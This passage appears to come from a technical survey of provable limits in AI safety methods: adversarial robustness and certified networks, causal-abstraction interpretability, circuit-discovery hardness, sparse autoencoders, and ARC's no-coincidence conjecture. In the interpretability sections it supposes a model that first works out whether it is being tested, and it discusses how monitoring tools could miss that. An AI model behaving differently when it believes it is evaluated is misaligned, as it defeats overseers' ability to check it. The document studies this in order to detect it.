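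Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023), in *Computability of Optimizers*, find the same pattern in finance, information theory and other fields. For example, suppose we choose w between −1 and 1 to make c × w as small as possible. The lowest value is −|c|, which a computer can approximate to any accuracy. But the best w is −1 if c is positive and 1 if c is negative, so if c might be on either side of zero, no choice of w is certain to be within 0.9 of the best one. Lee and colleagues prove that when the best solution jumps like this, no algorithm can approximate it for every problem in the family. An iterative method therefore has no reliable rule for when to stop.

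In this illustration, the failure is harmless to someone who only wants a low loss. If c is within a billionth of zero, every w gives a loss within two billionths of the minimum. The jump matters only if a safety claim holds for the exact optimum but not for solutions that score nearly as well.

The striped problem is worse, because the lowest achievable loss jumps too. This happens only because the network may multiply y by 1/δ, no matter how large 1/δ is. If developers cap the weights and use an ordinary loss such as the mean squared error, a tiny change in the data changes every network's loss only slightly, so the lowest achievable loss no longer jumps.

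### Computing with rounded numbers

Computers store images and weights with a limited number of digits, which removes much of the difficulty. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) studies quantised networks, whose data and weights are restricted to a fixed grid of values and so can be treated as whole numbers. If some quantised network of a given size produced the training data, an algorithm can always find one that matches those data exactly. The simplest such algorithm lists all quantised networks of that size and tests them one by one until one matches.

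Searching every possible network takes far too long, because 1,000 weights of eight bits each give 2^8,000 networks to try. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not yet provide usable training methods.

When inputs are real numbers, classification is hard at the boundaries between classes. If one class consists of numbers between 0 and 1 and the other of numbers between 2 and 3, an algorithm only has to compare the input with 1.5. If the classes touch, no algorithm can classify every input correctly, because it would have to read infinitely many digits of an input at the boundary. An algorithm also can't always flag the inputs on which it will fail.

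An algorithm can solve the problem once the inputs are rounded, but Boche and colleagues prove that if the original problem wasn't computable, no algorithm can tell for every input whether the rounded answer is faithful to the original problem. This matters little for photographs, which cameras record as whole numbers, but more for a robot that has to act on continuous distances and speeds. For digital data, the open question is how long it takes to find a robust network.

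### Robust classifiers that take too long to learn

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, consider four possible explanations for why known classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, learning one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

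A shortage of data is probably not why training fails to find robust networks. Suppose a family of 2^1,000 classifiers contains one that no permitted change to an input can fool. A learner can pick the classifier with the fewest errors on the training examples, counting an example as an error if any permitted change to it causes a mistake. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the family. For a robust error rate of 5%, the learner needs about 14,000 examples, leaving out a constant factor, but it still has to compare 2^1,000 classifiers.

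To show that computation can be the real obstacle, Bubeck and colleagues construct a task in which the inputs look like random noise except along a few hidden directions. The two classes are far apart along those directions, so a classifier that used them would be robust. But averages computed over either class are so close to those of pure noise that they give almost no information about where the directions are. A linear rule that also separates the classes is easy to learn, but small changes to the input make it misclassify.

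The proof covers learners that see the data only through averages, including stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The number of averages such a learner needs grows exponentially with the input dimension, even if each average is extremely accurate. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but a learner that uses the data differently might not face this limit. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a task that is hard for every efficient algorithm, and whose robust classifier tolerates changes about as large as the inputs. That result relies on a standard but unproved cryptographic assumption.

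Both tasks are artificial, and it is unclear whether recognising photographs is hard in the same way. People do it with few mistakes, which Bubeck and colleagues count as evidence that robust image classifiers exist. Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 reaches 74% accuracy under attack, after training on 300 million generated images with more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. If the trend continues, accuracy will level off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many. A missing algorithm would explain this as well as a real computational barrier would, since the trend covers only the methods that people have tried.

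### Networks built to be checked

The 74% figure also depends on the attacks that researchers used, and a better attack could lower it. A certificate would rule out every attack up to a stated size. But deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is stable around an input is NP-complete, so researchers look for networks that pass a fast, conservative test.

Interval bound propagation is one such test. It replaces each input number with a range and calculates a range for each neuron's output. This range always contains the true range but may be much too wide, because the calculation does not track how quantities are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1.

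Interval analysis can give different bounds for two networks that compute the same function. Let R(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The formulas 1 − R(x) + R(x − 1) and R(1 − R(x)) agree for every x. Both equal 1 for negative x, fall to 0 at x = 1 and stay there. For x between 0 and 2, interval analysis of the first formula gives bounds of −1 and 2, while the second gives 0 and 1, the exact range. Universal approximation concerns only the function a network computes, so it can't guarantee that a network with bounds tight enough to verify exists.

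*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box of inputs. So if an accurate and robust network exists, there is also one that is about as accurate and whose robustness can be confirmed simply by computing interval bounds. A developer who fails to train such a network can conclude that the network was too small or that the optimiser failed.

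The proof cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from bumps on a grid. It is constructive, but the number of bumps grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Baader and colleagues offer no training method. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends the guarantee to the rounded arithmetic that computers use by proving that a network can reproduce any rounded target function exactly.

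Wang and colleagues extended the theorem to most types of neuron and proved, under a standard complexity-theoretic assumption, that no efficient general construction exists. A logical formula can be written as a network that outputs 1 for assignments that satisfy it and 0 for the rest. If someone could quickly convert any network into one with accurate interval bounds, a single pass through the converted network would show whether the output can reach 1, and therefore whether the formula has a solution. Making a given robust network checkable can thus be intractable. But training doesn't have to convert an arbitrary network, because it can optimize for good bounds from the start. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), interval propagation is at the core of all the recent leading methods for this kind of training.

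### How much accuracy developers can certify

A second approach limits how strongly a network can amplify changes to its input. A network is 1-Lipschitz if its outputs never move further than its inputs do. Developers get this property by building every layer so that it can't stretch distances. If such a network's top class leads by a margin m, no input change shorter than m/√2 can alter its answer. For instance, a lead of 0.34 certifies a radius of 0.24, and computing it takes a single run of the network.

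Existence theorems partly answer the worry that the restriction excludes the networks worth having. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that certain 1-Lipschitz designs can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, although the case of several outputs is open. If such a network performs poorly on a task with one output, the design itself isn't the cause.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of this kind with up to two billion weights and compared them with earlier ones, including BRONet (2025). Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies. ImageNet is a much larger and harder collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

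| Network | Images | Certified radius | Accuracy without changes | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 87.2% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| BRONet | ImageNet | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

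These guarantees hold for particular trained networks, but the radii are small. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.14 allows a change of 36 brightness levels in one colour value, or about two thirds of a level in all of them. A common and far more demanding test lets every value change by up to eight levels at once. Baader and colleagues reported that the best certified accuracy on that test at the time was 32%, for a network that classified only 49% of unchanged images correctly.

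More training data and larger networks raise certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training data adds about five percentage points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at radius 1, Hu and colleagues gained 1.3 points by going from one billion weights to two billion.

The certificate also depends on the program that computes it. To estimate how much a layer can stretch distances, some programs use a method that approaches the true figure from below. If the method stops early, the estimate is too low and the certified radius is too large. Researchers who formally verified one certifier found exploitable errors in its original implementation. In one demonstration, that implementation certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius where attacks succeeded on more than 1.58% of them. Methods that approach the true figure from above avoid underestimating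 it.

Even a correct certificate guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same for similar images. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a valid certificate means it will make the same mistake on every image the certificate covers.

Extending these certificates to language models is harder. Standard attention layers, which are central to transformers, can amplify a change in their input without limit. Researchers have designed substitutes that limit this amplification, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of image networks. For text, one method certifies that an answer stays the same after a certain number of edits to the input. That would protect a content filter against a few misspelled words, but not against a harmful request that has been completely reworded.

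## Interpretability: when an explanation of a network is sure to exist

A robustness certificate shows that a network's answer won't change when its input changes slightly, but not how the network arrives at that answer. Interpretability researchers try to learn this from the network's internal activity. They want to know, for example, whether a well-behaved model answers a question directly or first works out whether it is being tested.

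### Causal abstraction

Anyone who claims that a network carries out an algorithm has to say which parts of the network correspond to which steps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example. The algorithm takes four bits, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs yes if both checks have the same result. In a small network that computes the same function, two ReLU neurons compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with negative results replaced by 0. Their values are equal only if x₁ = x₂, so together they correspond to the algorithm's check on the first pair.

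Researchers test this claim by intervening. On the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair is equal and the second isn't, so the answer is no. They run the network on 1, 0, 1, 0, record the two neurons' values, and copy them into the original run. In the algorithm, the same swap changes the first check to "unequal", so both checks agree and the answer becomes yes. The network passes if its answer also changes to yes. The share of such tests that it passes is the interchange intervention accuracy.

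In trained networks, a variable rarely has its own neurons. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to all the activations in a layer. They swap some of the resulting numbers between runs, then convert the full set back into activations. Gradient descent adjusts the map until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. Most studies use linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

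### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm for the same task. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
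- The network has enough layers and neurons to follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Because no two inputs have the same activations, an unrestricted map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables and store each one separately. A swap then creates a new combination of values, which the map can convert into any activations that produce the required answer. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The map is in effect a huge lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting.

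Suppose two algorithms give the same answers to every test question, but one first works out whether it is being tested. According to the theorem, a perfect map exists for each, so a developer can't tell from a perfect score which algorithm the network uses.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone can learn such maps from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. Their first task resembles the four-bit example, with blocks of four numbers in place of bits, and their network solved it with more than 99% accuracy. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stores the results of its checks. With a ten-layer non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where those results were stored. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map scored above 80% in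 the best of five runs.

The other task uses language models. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name Juana. The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the right one. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm with models of every size, and they scored 100% on untrained models. Untrained models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and presumably the map itself does most of the computation.

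If an explanation fits a random network as well as a trained one, a good fit gives no information about what training has produced. Philosophers have faced a similar problem for decades. Geiger and colleagues recount that early theories counted a physical system as running a program if its states could be mapped to the program's states, until "triviality arguments" convinced many that this was too easy to satisfy. One response was to require that the mapping also preserve cause and effect. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that it is still too weak if any map is allowed.

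### Restricting the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. For the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose roughly as the model's own ability did and came close to 100% only at the end of training, whereas an eight-layer map scored near 100% throughout. The linear score is therefore more informative. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task. Other researchers have found concepts that networks encode non-linearly, and a linear map could miss an algorithm that the network uses.

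Another remedy is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. They proposed limiting how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it, but never settled on a standard. Nobody can say, for instance, whether an eight-layer map that scores 100% is better evidence than a one-layer map that scores 90%.

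Testing on unfamiliar inputs seems more promising. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the learned maps scored poorly. Geiger and colleagues also think generalisation and prediction are the best ways to study which maps to allow. This test detects a map that has memorised names, but a map that has learned its own general method could still pass. Developers can also repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If the score is just as high, the explanation probably describes the map rather than the network.

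### Circuits that are hard to find

Sometimes a good explanation of a network is sure to exist but may take too long to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are removed. The whole network is itself a sufficient circuit, so every network has a smallest one.

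An explanation that is sure to exist can still be hard to find. There are about 3.4 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 neurons out of 1,000, too many to try one by one. Adolfi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a sufficient circuit of a given size exists is NP-complete, even for a single input. The problem stays hard if the network is shallow or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size. It is probably harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every input, because even checking a proposed circuit then means ruling out a disagreement on any input.

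| What to find | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Complete for a class above NP |
| Small set of neurons whose removal changes the network's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Open |

The last row covers quasi-minimal circuits, a relaxation of minimal circuits. Removing any neuron from a minimal circuit changes the output, but a quasi-minimal circuit needs only one neuron known to have this property and may contain many useless ones.

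If removing all the neurons changes a network's output, there is always a circuit that gives the original output but fails when one particular neuron is removed. This is because removing the neurons one by one, in any fixed order, must at some point change the output from right to wrong. Repeated halving finds such a point, just as it finds a zero of a continuous function that changes sign, so the existence proof also provides an algorithm. A network with 1,000 neurons needs about ten tests. Anyone can check the result by running the circuit with and without the critical neuron.

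But this kind of explanation is limited. The circuit might contain 900 of the network's 1,000 neurons. Removing the critical neuron breaks the circuit, but other neurons in the network may take over its function. To disable a dangerous behaviour, a developer needs neurons whose removal changes the whole network's output, and finding a small set of those is NP-complete.

Adolfi and colleagues think these results explain the mixed record of practical methods. The popular algorithm ACDC removes one component at a time as long as the network's behaviour hardly changes. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. Quasi-minimal circuits can look convincing on the tested inputs but still include useless components or fail on other inputs.

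The circuit a method finds can also depend on the examples used to define a concept. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing these examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. One would expect this if a network contains many quasi-minimal circuits and small details determine which one the search reaches. The paper addresses the problem by certifying that a circuit is stable under such changes.

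Adolfi and colleagues prove the worst-case hardness results for simple feedforward networks. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

### Sparse codes that encoders miss

Another approach describes a network's activations as combinations of features, which are directions in activation space that each represent a concept. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, as long as only a few are active at once. A sparse code lists the active features and their strengths.

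Under suitable conditions, an activation provably has only one sufficiently sparse code, and a solver can provably find it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) gives figures for a million features, of which 100 are active. Ignoring constant factors, a solver can recover the code from about 920 dimensions, while a purely linear method needs about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions.

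Solvers are slow because they take many steps to find the code for each activation. A sparse autoencoder instead trains an encoder, usually a single layer, to produce the code in one step. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder can't always find the right code, even when exact recovery is possible, and calls this shortfall the amortisation gap.

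An encoder can miss an active feature even when every activation has exactly one code, meaning one possible set of feature strengths. Suppose three features are arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. At most two are active at once and their strengths are never negative, so every point in the plane has exactly one code. If features 1 and 2 have strengths 1 and 3, an encoder that measures how far the activation extends along each arrow gets 1 − 3/2 = −0.5 for feature 1. It replaces this with 0, which wrongly marks the feature as absent. Different weights can't fix this in general, because the correct formula for feature 1 depends on whether feature 2 or feature 3 is active with it, and a single weighted sum with a cut-off can't match both formulas.

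A more complex encoder can narrow the gap. O'Neill and colleagues found that encoders with a hidden layer recovered codes more accurately for little extra computation, and produced more interpretable features on the language model GPT-2. Using a solver can take far more computation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained encoders with matching pursuit, a solver that picks features one at a time and recalculates their strengths. For one unusually efficient design, matching pursuit reduced the relative error by 0.024 but ran 2.6 times slower than the trained encoder. For an ordinary sparse autoencoder, it was about 11,000 times slower.

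Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the main problem is the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the set of feature directions it learns, rather than its encoder. When they kept the learned dictionary and replaced the encoder with a solver, the results were still poor because many of the directions were wrong. With the true dictionary, the same solver recovered the features almost perfectly, including in combinations absent from the training data. Theory guarantees that varied enough data determine the dictionary too, but the methods they tested failed to learn it when the number of features was large.

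They could diagnose this only because they had generated the data and knew the true features. For a real language model, researchers can check that a code is sparse and reproduces the activation, but they have no list of true features to compare it with. Even so, sparse coding with a learned dictionary outperformed a standard type of sparse autoencoder on all eight classification datasets the researchers tried with Gemma-2-2B.

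### The no-coincidence conjecture

Researchers who look for circuits or sparse codes assume that explanations take a particular form. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bets more generally that every surprising behaviour of a network has some explanation, whether or not people could understand it. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

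The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are built from logic gates and always give different outputs for different inputs. A reversible circuit that maps 3n bits to 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

A circuit that behaves randomly would have property P only by an extraordinary coincidence. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about 10^−445. But some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones.

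The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program, the verifier, which reads a circuit and a string of advice and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as the explanation. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without property P, the advice would be a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The weaker version lets the verifier accept some circuits that lack the property. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern. By the same kind of estimate, it has property P with a probability of about 37%. The verifier must accept every such circuit that has the property, but the only structure it can use is the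 unchanged first n bits, so it will also accept many of the other 63%. Acceptance therefore shows only that property P would be no great coincidence, which is much less than a safety guarantee requires.

The conjecture is non-constructive in two ways, since it gives no method for finding either the verifier or the advice. Even with a verifier, a brute-force search for the advice could take exponential time. ARC suspects that the conjecture can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have property P by chance. Researchers might still find a verifier that very probably works.

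ARC has practical reasons to care whether explanations exist. A trained network makes far fewer errors than a random one, which is a surprising property in the same sense. If the network's structure explains this, a program might use the explanation to estimate how often the network will fail catastrophically, or to notice when the network produces a good-looking output in an unusual way. Neither use requires people to understand the explanation. If the conjecture turned out false, ARC might lose confidence that networks can be explained, and might change direction.

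### From random networks to trained ones

An explanation may exist and still be impossible to extract from the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except the program's outputs. Whoever scrambled it would know the explanation, but an outsider with only the code could not recover it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) therefore proposes watching the whole training process and recording each piece of structure as it forms.

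Researchers would pass this structure as advice to a program that estimates the network's behaviour from its weights. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* states the working conjecture that, with suitable advice, such estimates can be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has shown this without any advice for one class of networks, feedforward networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of these networks without running them. For example, if a ReLU neuron's weighted sum follows a standard bell curve, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. ARC's method carries such statistics from layer to layer, with corrections for departures from a bell curve.

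For a wide enough network with n neurons per layer, ARC's method needs about n times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer to run because the researchers hadn't optimised it for their hardware. The gain for rare events, which random samples easily miss, matters more for safety. With about as much computation as it takes to sample N inputs, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

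These results hold on average over random weights. The method breaks down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve it. Training also creates structure that the method doesn't track. ARC hasn't yet fully understood any non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and the full title of *AlgZoo* calls models with fewer than 1,500 parameters "uninterpreted".

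In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. ARC is also betting that explaining what a network does isn't much harder than training it, so that gradient descent could find the explanation too, but he puts the chance of that below one half. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems can replace its researchers. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
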